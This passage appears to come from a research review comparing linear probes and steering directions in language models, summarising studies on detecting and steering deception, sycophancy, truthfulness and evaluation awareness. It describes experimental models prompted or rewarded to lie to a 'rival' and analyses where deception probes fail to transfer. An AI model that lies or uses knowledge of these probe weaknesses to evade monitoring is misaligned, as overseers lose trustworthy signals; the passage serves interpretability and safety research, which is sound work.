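Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found the same split between detection and steering for concepts unrelated to truth. Their large benchmark, *AxBench*, compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at four sites in two Gemma models. They fitted each direction on 144 examples and tested detection on examples that included harder cases, such as texts using a related word in a different sense. To measure steering, they had a language model rate whether each answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, then combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

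Difference of means and a logistic-regression probe had average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their steering scores were 0.239 and 0.098. The benchmark also included a direction trained both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. This direction had the highest steering score of the three, 0.543, but a similar average AUROC of 0.938.

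The averages hide some variation between sites:

| Site | AUROC: trained for both | AUROC: difference of means | AUROC: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.952 | 0.948 | 0.940 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.965 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.966 | 0.955 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.869 | 0.921 | 0.942 |

At every site, the direction trained for both tasks steered best and logistic regression steered worst. At the first three sites, the directions that steered better also detected slightly better or equally well. At layer 31 of the larger model, the directions that steered better detected worse, and by a wider margin. Someone who studied only the first three sites might have concluded that steering predicts detection.

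Whether truth probes reach equal accuracy depends on the data. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which has varied questions and wordings, and sentiment on restaurant and business reviews. The best probe in each of their six combinations of model and concept had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 on held-out examples, while difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Difference of means had steered truthfulness better than the best probe in all three models, so the direction with more causal effect was the worse detector even within its own dataset.

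Marks and Tegmark's rigid templates may have made the two estimators look more alike than they are on ordinary text, because sentences that differ only in a city and a country leave less unrelated variation for logistic regression to correct. Sadeghi and Becker did not test their directions on other truthfulness data, so they can't say whether the better detector would still have been better on it.

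### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy in one pipeline

All these comparisons used different models, concepts and measures. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, put both estimators through a single procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three behaviours:

- **Deception.** The training examples are unfinished factual sentences in conversations that tell the assistant to be either honest or deceptive. One new dataset gives identical answers under honest and deceptive circumstances. The other contains role-plays in which the answer itself is honest or a lie.
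- **High-stakes awareness.** The training examples are invented requests, such as help with assessing a failing dam or designing a park. The new data are real conversations between people and an assistant.
- **Sycophancy.** A professor states a belief about a topic such as geography, and the assistant either agrees with a false claim or gives the truth. The new data use the same format for arithmetic.

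Each example has many tokens, so a probe needs some way to combine them. Bajwa and Poesio used the last token alone, the average over all relevant tokens, or a weighting trained together with a logistic classifier. They steered along three of the resulting directions, leaving out those fitted on the last token.

To measure the effect, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. They steered only the transcript's tokens and recorded how far the answer moved from "NO" towards "YES", as a normalised indirect effect. The table gives this effect for a push of two class gaps. The difference-of-means and logistic-regression rows use averages over tokens.

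| New data | Probe | AUROC, own data | AUROC, new data | Effect, own data | Effect, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, identical answers | Difference of means | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.53 | 0.05 |
| | Logistic regression | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| | Learned weighting | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Deception, role-plays | Difference of means | 1.000 | 0.654 | 1.53 | 0.35 |
| | Logistic regression | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
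| | Learned weighting | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | Difference of means | 0.962 | 0.737 | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.993 | 0.774 | 1.39 | 0.32 |
| | Learned weighting | 0.996 | 0.755 | 1.54 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Difference of means | 0.928 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.970 | 0.825 | 0.07 | about 0 |
| | Learned weighting | 0.974 | 0.861 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

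For deception in role-plays and for high stakes, logistic regression was the best detector on new data and difference of means had the largest steering effect. The pattern was reversed for sycophancy, where difference of means fitted on the last token was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic, and the direction with learned weighting steered best.

Bajwa and Poesio think the format of the sycophancy data explains part of this reversal. A sycophantic reply and a candid one are often identical until the final word or number. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the difference, whereas using only the last token or a learned weighting can preserve it. But the best detector was among the directions they didn't use for steering, so it might also have steered best.

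The steering curve for sycophancy is also hard to interpret. With difference of means, the effect on the training topics was 0.19 at half a class gap, −0.53 at one gap and 0.68 at two. If the direction moved the model's judgement smoothly, the effect would not change sign like this, so the value at two gaps is poor evidence of a real causal effect.

### Reading in one layer and steering in another

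Bajwa and Poesio chose separate layers for detection and steering. For deception, detection peaked at layer 12 and steering worked best across layers 11 to 15. For both high stakes and sycophancy, steering worked best across layers 6 to 10, but detection peaked at layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap for truthfulness. In another copy of the same Llama model, steering along the difference of means worked best at layer 10, where it raised the margin of the true answer over the best false one by 0.455 on a log scale. At layer 24, the gain was only 0.041. The AUROC of the best probe at each layer barely changed, from 0.946 to 0.939.

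Steering in a late layer may have less effect because the model has fewer layers left to act on the change, while a probe can still read the information from the residual stream. Whatever the cause, a weak steering effect in a late layer is little evidence of how well a probe there detects falsehoods, so the best layer for steering may not be the best layer for detection.

### When the model's verdict and its behaviour disagree

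Bajwa and Poesio also removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation, had the steered model write a new one, and had another language model rate the result from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. Most ratings changed little on new data. For high stakes in real conversations, difference of means had an effect of 1.34 on the model's yes/no verdicts, but the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, no direction changed the average rating by more than 1.4 points.

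High stakes on the original kind of data was an exception, where difference of means raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54, in line with the change in verdicts. For sycophancy, the verdicts and ratings moved in opposite directions. At one class gap, difference of means made the model less likely to call an arithmetic transcript sycophantic, but raised the rating of the model's own replies from 1.04 to 9.42. Those replies were also much less coherent.

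Whether a direction counts as causal can therefore depend on which output is measured. A verdict about a transcript is closer to detection, because both concern text that already exists. Someone who wants to change what a model writes would care more about the ratings. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and Bajwa and Poesio did not check the rating model against human judges.

They also mention that using difference of means to pick both the detection layer and the steering block slightly favours that estimator. They say they did not check how well the sycophancy probes separate sycophantic from honest agreement. Both kinds of reply repeat what the user said, so a probe could score well partly by detecting the repetition.

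### Comparing effect with the loss on new data

Bajwa and Poesio's table allows a more direct check than the one they ran. It includes causal effects measured on the original kind of data, which a researcher would have before seeing a new domain. If causal effect predicts transfer, the direction with the largest effect should lose the least AUROC in the new domain.

| New data | Order by effect on own data | Loss: difference of means | Loss: logistic regression | Loss: learned weighting |
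|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, identical answers | Difference of means, learned weighting, logistic regression | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| Deception, role-plays | Difference of means, learned weighting, logistic regression | 0.346 | 0.294 | 0.343 |
| High stakes | Difference of means, learned weighting, logistic regression | 0.225 | 0.219 | 0.241 |
| Sycophancy | Learned weighting, difference of means, logistic regression | 0.126 | 0.145 | 0.113 |

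The forecast is exactly right for deception with identical answers and for sycophancy, exactly wrong for deception in role-plays, and neither right nor wrong for high stakes. Both successes are on the new data most similar to the training data. The forecast does worse on larger shifts, where it would be more useful.

These orderings are weak evidence. Three directions can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect match will happen by chance one time in six. The set with identical answers has just 54 examples, too few to separate AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.992. For high stakes and sycophancy, the probes also started with different AUROCs, so the comparison mixes causal effect with how good each probe already was.

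The larger problem is that Bajwa and Poesio fitted new directions in the layers they steered. For high stakes and sycophancy, they did not steer the layer they used for detection, so the steering effects and the AUROCs come from different directions. The layers overlap only for deception, at layer 12. Steering that layer alone, along the directions used as probes there, would measure steering effect and AUROC on the same directions. All three of these directions have a perfect AUROC for deception in their own domain.

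## Directions that change outputs but do not carry over to new data

Some directions change a model's output but are poor detectors in new domains. The likely-text direction in LLaMA-2-13B is one example, though it was not fitted to truth labels. Huang and colleagues found early-layer features that had strong effects but only weakly predicted correct answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad provide more direct evidence from a probe fitted to tell true statements from false ones. They measured both steering effect and transfer for four probes in 16 open models, and concluded that this probe had a strong causal effect but did not generalise.

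### Three labels and five criteria

The models have about 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, with 6,900 to 8,500 statements each. About half of the statements contain "not". Each dataset has true statements, false statements and some that are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up the names in these statements by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, then removed any that turned out to exist. A model can't have learned anything about such a place, so they want a probe to label the statement "neither".

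They judge a probe by five criteria:

- **Correlation:** it classifies held-out statements from its own dataset.
- **Generalisation:** it classifies statements from the other datasets.
- **Selectivity:** it does not call a statement true or false when it is neither.
- **Manipulation:** moving activations along its direction changes the model's output.
- **Locality:** the change mainly affects the relevant tokens.

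Two of the four steered probes are trained only on true and false statements: difference of means and the truth-and-polarity probe that Bürger and colleagues introduced in *Truth is Universal*. The truth-and-polarity probe adds a second direction for whether a statement is negated. To add a "neither" label to both probes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used extra labelled statements to find which scores are typical of each class. A statement is labelled "neither" if its score fits both classes or neither of them.

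The other two probes are fitted on all three labels. One is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between classes, fitted at the last token. The other is the new multiple-instance probe, which uses every token. A provisional classifier is first fitted on the assumption that at least one token in a true statement carries the signal. Only the high-scoring tokens in the part that determines whether the statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", are then labelled positive, and a final classifier is fitted to the relabelled tokens. Separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither" are trained this way and then combined.

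### Steering with a control

A push can make many words more or less likely without having anything to do with truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore use a difference-in-differences test, which compares the true ending of a statement with random tokens:

1. Cut "The city of Riga is in Latvia" before "Latvia", and record the log probability of "Latvia" and of a random sequence with the same number of tokens.
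2. Add the direction to the activation at the last remaining token, "in", and record how much each log probability changes.
3. Subtract the direction instead, and record both changes again.
4. Take the difference between the two changes for "Latvia", and subtract the same difference for the random tokens.

Writing Δ for a change in log probability, and + or − for adding or subtracting the direction, the effect is

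β₃ = (Δ⁺correct − Δ⁻correct) − (Δ⁺random − Δ⁻random)

Suppose adding the direction raises "Latvia" by 0.5 and the random tokens by 0.2, while subtracting it lowers "Latvia" by 0.7 and the random tokens by 0.1. Then β₃ is (0.5 + 0.7) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.9. In practice, a regression estimates β₃ over all the statements. The normalised interaction effect is the size of β₃ divided by the residual standard deviation, which measures the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. If that standard deviation were 2, the effect in this example would be 0.45.

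They steered by one or three standard deviations of the probe's scores. For each probe, model and dataset, they steered in the five layers where the probe classified best and kept the layer with the median effect. They pooled the results from the 48 combinations of model and dataset using a method that allows the true effect to vary among them.

### Effect and transfer side by side

The table shows the pooled effects for the larger push. The last two columns give the average Matthews correlation coefficient, a classification score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The scores cover all test statements, including those that the multiple-instance probe would normally leave unclassified.

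| Probe | Normalised interaction effect (95% interval) | Combinations with a significant effect | Score on own dataset | Score on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.155 (0.116–0.193) | 24 of 48 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Support vector machine | 0.334 (0.267–0.402) | 34 of 48 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Truth and polarity | 0.411 (0.332–0.491) | 40 of 48 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Multiple-instance | 0.439 (0.357–0.520) | 41 of 48 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

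The truth-and-polarity direction steers almost as well as the best direction, but its probe scores much lower on other datasets than the support vector machine does. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the direction captures a causally relevant but noisy signal that does not generalise. They describe their own probe as the only one that is robust, transferable and causal.

The new probe transfers only slightly better than the support vector machine. Over all statements, it scores 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.61 to 0.77 for the support vector machine. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report higher scores for the new probe, from 0.82 to 0.88 depending on the training dataset, but these exclude the statements it left unclassified.

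If the truth-and-polarity result is correct, it counts against the fourth premise of the argument for causal validation, that a model uses the same feature for truth in every domain. The model would use the direction for statements about cities, say, but not for statements about medicines. Steering along the city direction on statements about medicines would test this directly, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do not report doing so.

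### What the third label does to the scores

The low score has a simpler possible explanation, which is that the truth-and-polarity probe never saw a "neither" statement during fitting. Imagine a probe that gets every true and false statement right but divides the invented ones evenly between "true" and "false". With the mix of labels in these datasets, it would score only 0.66 on cities, 0.77 on medicines and 0.51 on words, an average of 0.65. The truth-and-polarity probe's 0.49 on other datasets looks much better against 0.65 than against a perfect 1. (A binary probe can beat 0.65 if the check for typical scores catches enough of the invented statements, but for difference of means it usually missed most of them.)

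The scores by training dataset support the same conclusion. When fitted on words, the truth-and-polarity probe scored about 0.41 on held-out statements about words but 0.62 on the other two datasets. Scoring lower on its own training dataset would be strange for a truth direction, but it fits a probe that does poorly on "neither" statements. Such a probe will tend to do worst on words whatever its training data, because 41% of the word statements use invented names, compared with 24% of the city statements and 14% of the medical ones.

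How much a probe's score drops on new data matters as well as its final score. The truth-and-polarity probe loses the least of the four, falling from 0.57 to 0.49. Difference of means starts at about the same score but has a much smaller causal effect, and it falls to 0.29. The support vector machine and the multiple-instance probe also start close together, and the one with the larger causal effect again loses less, though the gap is small. Comparing probes with similar scores in their own domain therefore gives some support to causal validation as a predictor of transfer, the opposite of what the truth-and-polarity case seemed to show.

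Two pairs are too few to be strong evidence. The rankings of all four probes by effect and by transfer differ only by a swap of two adjacent probes, but rankings at least that similar would occur by chance one time in six.

It is also unclear whether the steering effects and the scores come from the same directions. For the two probes with three labels, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered only along the direction of the "true" classifier, but the scores combine all three classifiers. For difference of means, they give δ as the direction in their pseudocode but score statements along Σ⁻¹δ. They fit the truth direction of the truth-and-polarity probe by least squares, which in principle also gives a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. The difference-of-means and truth-and-polarity probes may therefore detect truth along similar directions, and differ mainly in the part that handles negation and in the vector used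 for steering.

### Why difference of means came last

In most of the earlier comparisons, the difference-of-means direction steered better than directions fitted to classify. In this test it came last, behind three classifier directions. Several features of the test could explain the reversal.

One possible reason is where the steering takes place. A model reads from left to right, so its activation at "in" is the same whether the next word is "Latvia" or "Ecuador". At that token, there is not yet a gap between true and false statements. The earlier result that adding δ closes the whole gap, if later layers respond linearly, applies to steering at a point where true and false statements already differ. Difference of means therefore loses its built-in advantage. This would explain why it no longer performs best, but not why it does worse than the support vector machine and the truth-and-polarity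 probe, whose directions were also learned at the end of the statement.

The choice of layer might explain that. On city statements, difference of means classified best about 73% of the way through the model on average, while the truth-and-polarity probe did best at about 50%. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered with each probe in the layers where it classified best, so they probably used later layers for difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering along the difference of means was about ten times as effective at layer 10 of a Llama model as at layer 24.

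The size of the push may not be comparable across probes either. If the researchers measured the spread of scores along Σ⁻¹δ but pushed along δ, as their notation suggests, "three standard deviations" means something different for difference of means than for the other probes.

This test also measures which words the model predicts next, whereas Marks and Tegmark measured whether the model labelled a finished statement true or false. Random tokens are an easy control, because a push that made every country's name more likely would raise "Latvia" relative to them and pass the test without having anything to do with truth. A false but plausible ending such as "Estonia" would be a stricter control. The normalised interaction effect also ignores the sign of β₃, so a direction that makes true endings less likely can score as highly as one that makes them more likely.

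These differences are enough to explain the conflict even if both sets of results are right. Settling the question would require running both tests on the same directions in the same layers.

### A verified site with a failing detector

A probe can also fail when it is fitted at a site that interventions have validated. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) tested this in a transformer with only 25.7 million parameters, using success criteria fixed in advance. The model receives observations from an invented causal system, or "world", and has to predict what happens to Y when someone sets X to a given value. In some worlds, the correlation between X and Y has the opposite sign to the causal effect. On new worlds where hidden factors distort the correlation, the model's predictions tend to follow the correlation, although a probe can read the causal structure from its activations.

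Xun replaced the middle-layer activations over the observations with those from a run without the problem. In the 48 of 608 worlds that qualified for the test, this reproduced on average 89% of the change in the answer that blanking out the observations causes. These activations therefore affect the model's answer.

A linear detector was then fitted at that site to recognise when the model needed correcting. In validation it raised no false alarms and identified half of the worlds where correction was needed, according to the main text (the abstract describes the calibration differently). On new data it fired on about 7% of the model's responses in ordinary worlds, where correction would do harm, and on none of the 2,400 responses in worlds where correction was needed.

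Xun calls this an inversion, but the 2,400 responses are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because they come from only 50 worlds. If responses to the same world mostly agree, the result amounts to about 3 of 40 ordinary worlds against 0 of 50 others, a difference that could be due to chance. The detector was certainly useless on the cases that mattered. It also had few positive examples to learn from, only 9 of the 40 worlds set aside for calibration.

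The failure concerns the third premise, that an intervention identifies the features the model uses. Replacing whole activations showed that something at the site drives the answer, but it did not identify the direction the detector read. A causal test of the site therefore does not protect a probe from failing on new data if the probe was derived from labels alone.

Xun then removed the detector and steered every response along a direction computed from the same site. Xun fitted a line predicting the model's responses from the true causal effect. A perfect model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Steering reduced the intercept from 0.38 to 0.26, short of the target of 0.08, but it also reduced the slope from 0.82 to 0.57. Both fell by about 31%, so steering mostly made all the responses smaller instead of correcting the model's bias. A graded change in output can look like partial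 success even when the direction does not control the intended behaviour.

The task doesn't involve true and false statements, and one tiny model can't show how common the problem is. The experiment is most useful as a warning against choosing a site by patching and then trusting any probe fitted there.

### A causal direction that responds to irrelevant text

A model can use a truth direction whose readings change with the surrounding text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of sentences in which a premise is relevant to a hypothesis. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet". Another dataset uses school science questions, with premises that support the right answer and contradict the wrong one. The prompt labels each sentence "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads the activation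 at that word.

To test whether the direction has a causal role, they took premises that the prompt called correct and shifted their activations along it towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. They then measured the hypothesis's score along the same direction. Scores fell for hypotheses that the premise supported and rose for those it contradicted, with the largest change about ten percentage points. If the model had just copied the shift from the premise to the hypothesis, both groups of scores would have moved the same way, so the direction seems to help work out what follows from the premise.

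Logistic regression had a smaller effect than difference of means. All the pushes had the same length, so push length can't explain the difference. However, Schouten and colleagues measured the effect using the direction itself, not the model's answer, so the test shows that the direction affects later activations but doesn't show that it controls what the model says.

The same kind of direction also responded to text that should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, and compared the change in the hypothesis's score with the change that the real premise had caused. A ratio of 0 would mean that the probe ignored the irrelevant text, and 1 that it reacted as strongly as to the real premise. These are the ratios for Llama-2-7B, at the layer where each probe was most accurate:

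| Dataset | Probe | Fitted with premises? | Random characters | Unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Logistic regression | No | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| | Difference of means | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| | Logistic regression | Yes | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| | Difference of means | Yes | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Picture descriptions | Logistic regression | No | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| | Difference of means | No | 0.99 | 1.10 |
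| | Logistic regression | Yes | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | Difference of means | Yes | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Fitting the probes on text with premises roughly halved the problem in several cases but did not remove it. The model's own preference between "correct" and "incorrect" was no better, with ratios on the science questions of 0.96 for random characters and 0.90 for an unrelated premise. The probes may therefore be picking up a real weakness in how the model judges statements, which a causal test can't screen out because the model itself has it.

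This challenges the fourth premise in a different way from the truth-and-polarity case. The model may use the same direction in every context, but a given position along it does not always indicate the same thing about truth. How much this harms detection depends on whether irrelevant text shifts all scores by the same amount. If it does, a fixed cut-off will fail but AUROC will stay the same. Schouten and colleagues report the size of the shifts, but this doesn't show whether they are uniform.

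Instruction tuning may strengthen the dependence on context. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-7B, one trained only to predict text and one also trained to follow instructions. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned version, a hypothesis's score depended more on whether the premise was labeled correct in the prompt. They suggest that an instruction-tuned model is more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even those that conflict with its own evaluation. In a conversation built on a false claim, a direction with this dependence could give high scores to falsehoods that follow from the claim, and a causal test on standalone statements would not reveal the problem.

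## Directions that carry over to new data but barely change outputs

Ying and colleagues found that steering along a direction that classified statements from every domain made a model's answers slightly worse, while steering along most directions that worked in only one domain made them slightly better. If a direction's causal effect predicted how well it transfers, the direction that worked in every domain should have improved the answers most.

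### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues' five basic truth types are definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. For the ethical type, the model reads a description of an action followed by the reply "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". They added sycophantic lies and a set in which the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person. In that set, they count true statements as lies because such statements defy the user's expectation. They also used existing tests of deception, which involve insider trading, role-play and deliberately poor performance.

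Their procedure for separating the directions fits a probe, removes its direction from the activations and fits another, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT:

1. Fit one probe on all domains together. Its weight vector is the first general direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, fit a new probe on what remains, and repeat.
3. Do the same for groups of domains that share something the others lack, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional types.
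4. Take each domain by itself, then fit and remove several more directions using only its data. These are the specific directions.

Each direction is at right angles to all those removed before it. (The main text lists 14 shared directions removed before step 4, while captions in the appendix imply 21 or 22.)

In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the accuracy of the first general direction ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. The specific directions were accurate in their own domains but mostly close to 50% elsewhere.

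These figures don't measure transfer in the usual sense. The researchers fitted the general direction on examples from every domain they scored it on, so its scores don't show that it would work on a new one. The specific directions fail in other domains largely because the procedure had already removed most of what the domains share.

Some directions fall between the two extremes. Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to classify one truth type, then refitted probes on the others. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own types but transferred to only some of the rest. The best fit to these results gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

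### Steering along both kinds

For the causal test, they repeated the extraction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the factual datasets of earlier researchers such as Azaria and Mitchell. This gave 14 specific directions and one general one. They added each direction at layer 15 with a single fixed strength while the model processed 1,024 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

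log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering increased this gap by 0.05 on average along the specific directions and reduced it by 0.07 along the general one. Both changes are small. If the correct answer was ten times as likely as the wrong one before steering, it would be about 10.5 times as likely after average steering along a specific direction and 9.3 times as likely after steering along the general direction.

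The effects were larger where the model was already confident. In the most confident tenth of questions, the gap changed by about +0.10 and −0.11. The gap hardly changed where the model had favoured the wrong answer, so steering mostly reinforced correct answers that the model already favoured. The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

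The general direction therefore has as large an effect on outputs as the specific directions do on average, but with the wrong sign. Whether this contradicts the causal hypothesis depends on whether a causal effect means any change in the output or only the intended change.

### Why the general direction might steer badly

The test questions are one likely reason. SimpleQA covers facts, and most of the specific directions come from datasets that do too. The general direction also has to classify sycophantic lies. The specific direction for sycophancy harmed the answers even more than the general one did. A test that included sycophancy could produce a different ranking.

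Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction is a mixture of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. Suppose a push along a factual direction raises the gap by 0.10 and an equal push along a sycophancy direction lowers it by 0.20. If the two directions are at right angles, an equal push along their average changes the gap by (0.10 − 0.20)/√2, or about −0.07.

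The example matches the measured figure, but the explanation can't apply to the domain-specific directions in the experiment. The procedure made those orthogonal to the general direction, so the general direction can't be a mixture of them. If the answers depended only on them, steering along the general direction would have had no effect. If the general direction is a mixture, it must be a mixture of other domain-specific directions, which the earlier steps had removed. Steering along probes fitted to single domains, without removing anything first, would test this.

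Another possibility is that the push disturbs unrelated features. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies errors on medical questions, points out that models can store more features than they have dimensions, so features share directions. Adding a multiple of one feature's direction then changes other features too. This could explain why the general direction made both answers more likely.

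The experiment is too limited to decide between these explanations. It covers one model, one layer and one steering strength, with no random directions for comparison. The reported accuracies also come from the 70-billion-parameter model and the steering effects from the smaller one, so the two measurements are of different directions.

### Two readings of the same probe

Jayabahu's game, in which a model reports a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, allows a closer comparison, because the directions come from the same model and layer. Jayabahu uses the term perfect aliasing for the ambiguity in ally conversations, where the labels can't show whether a probe reads the true bit or the called-for answer. With a rival, the two labels are always opposites, so for any probe

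AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the called-for answer = 1

The earlier scores of 0.006 and 0.994 are therefore one result, not two.

The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly. This is not evidence of transfer, because the probe had about twice as many training examples, and they included conversations with a rival.

Probes that are equally accurate on ally conversations can perform very differently on rival conversations. In a Llama model whose prompt told it to lie to rivals, two probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. One came from the prompt under test and the other from a differently worded prompt. On the same rival conversations, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. This pair could be used to test directly whether causal effect predicts transfer, but Jayabahu steered Gemma and Qwen models instead.

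### Small doses, large doses and a floor

Jayabahu steered two versions of Gemma-2-9B, one rewarded for lying to rivals and one told to lie in its prompt. At layer 32 of 42, small pushes (at most 8.6% of the typical activation length) along the direction fitted on both kinds of conversation had no clear effect. The rewarded model gave no truthful answers to rivals in 1,000 trials at any of these sizes, and the prompted model's rate of truthful answers stayed between 21% and 23%.

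The first result is subject to a floor effect. The rewarded model never told a rival the truth even without a push, so the experiment could not have detected a push that made it lie more. The prompted model has the same problem when the bit is 0, because it always lied in that case, but not when the bit is 1.

Larger pushes, up to 1.35 times the typical activation length, produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 in the rewarded model. In the prompted model, when the bit was 1, the truthful share under these pushes ranged from 37% to 52%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Pushes along the ally-fitted direction moved it much more, to between 16% and 93%, even though that direction was the worse detector of truth at this layer.

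The difference depends on the layer, as these results from the prompted model show:

| Layer | Cosine between the two directions | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | About equal |
| 16 | 0.986 | About equal |
| 24 | 0.773 | Ally-fitted direction stronger, until both take full control at large doses |
| 32 | 0.603 | Ally-fitted direction stronger |
| 40 | 0.540 | Neither has much effect |

These results don't show that the model uses the direction as a record of the truth. Every trial received the same push, which could make the answer "1" more likely whatever the bit was. A model that read the bit at layer 32 and then reversed it for a rival should have answered "1" less often when pushed towards 1. The prompted model answered "1" more often, which suggests that the push acted on the answer rather than on the model's record of the bit.

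Ablation also couldn't show whether the model used the bit, because it never completely removed the bit. Removing the direction fitted on both kinds of conversation left the rewarded model's behaviour unchanged, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from what remained. Jayabahu then removed up to eight directions. At layer 32, new probes still scored about 0.6 after two, four or eight removals, slightly above the 0.58 threshold set by shuffled labels. At layer 24, they scored above 0.9. Replacing the whole activation with one from an ally conversation did flip nearly all the answers, so they depended on something in the activations.

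### When the model has to work out the bit

The best evidence for a direction that carries over to new data but barely changes outputs comes from a harder version of the game, in which the prompt gives information, such as the lengths of two queues, and a rule for deriving the bit from it. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally and rival conversations that used two such templates, then tested it on two others with different subjects and wording. The probe's AUROC on those two was 0.962 at layer 32 of Gemma.

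In the same task and at the same layer, when the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers varied by only 2 percentage points under steering along a direction fitted on both kinds of conversation. It varied by 8 points under steering along the ally-fitted direction, although ally-fitted probes in this task were often no better than chance on conversations with rivals. The direction that affected answers less was again the better detector.

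Several things weaken this comparison. It's unclear from the records which version of Gemma Jayabahu steered, and both effects are small. The new templates also require the same kind of calculation as the old ones. Jayabahu tested a direction from the original game, where the prompt states the bit, on this game, and the direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the rewarded model.

### Six readable states, one supposedly impossible to steer

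A study of other internal states also tests whether directions that don't steer a model transfer worse. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call metacognitive states, such as whether a model treats a question as a test. For each of six states, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question with different framing. For "audience expertise", one prompt asked for an explanation for a PhD researcher and the other for a five-year-old. They fitted logistic-regression probes on mathematics and exam questions, then applied them to SimpleQA without refitting.

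They steered by adding or subtracting a vector of length one and scored the style of the answers. They concluded that audience expertise is easy to read but has no causal effect. For the Qwen models with 14 and 30 billion parameters, the table shows the probe's accuracy on SimpleQA and the difference in style score between adding and subtracting each direction.

| State | Effect, 14B | Accuracy on new questions, 14B | Effect, 30B | Accuracy on new questions, 30B |
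|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being evaluated | −0.50 | 0.97 | −0.18 | 0.78 |
| Own capability | +0.29 | 0.97 | −0.14 | 0.81 |
| Risk | +0.01 | 0.81 | −0.12 | 0.50 |
| Effort | −0.14 | 0.88 | +0.44 | 0.72 |
| Audience expertise | −0.05 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| Sticking to the task | +0.02 | 1.00 | +0.13 | 1.00 |

The audience expertise probe classified every new example correctly in both models. The 30B model is the better test because all six of its probes scored 99% or 100% on the original questions. In that model, the effort direction had the largest steering effect, but its probe scored only 72% on the new questions. Larger steering effects didn't go with better transfer in either model. The rank correlation between steering effect and accuracy on new questions was 0.09 in the 14B model and −0.38 in the 30B model.

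These correlations are very uncertain because they cover only six states, and each steering effect in the table comes from only 16 questions. The transfer test was also easy. The new prompts reused the original framing sentences, so a probe could have passed by detecting the request for a PhD-level explanation.

The claim that audience expertise is inert is also weaker than it looks. In the 14B model, the directions for risk and for sticking to the task had even smaller effects than audience expertise. In the largest model (235B), steering along audience expertise changed the score by −0.50, one of the larger effects in that model. The 235B model adds little to the transfer comparison, though, because its accuracies on the new questions are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests there were only four test examples.

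The steering may have been too weak in the other models, since Li and colleagues did not scale it to the size of the activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a pilot in which steering along a dishonesty direction had negligible or inconsistent effects, which led to a procedure for calibrating the steering strength. A flat response over many strengths is better evidence that a direction has no effect. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports such responses for directions that a probe could read.

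### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

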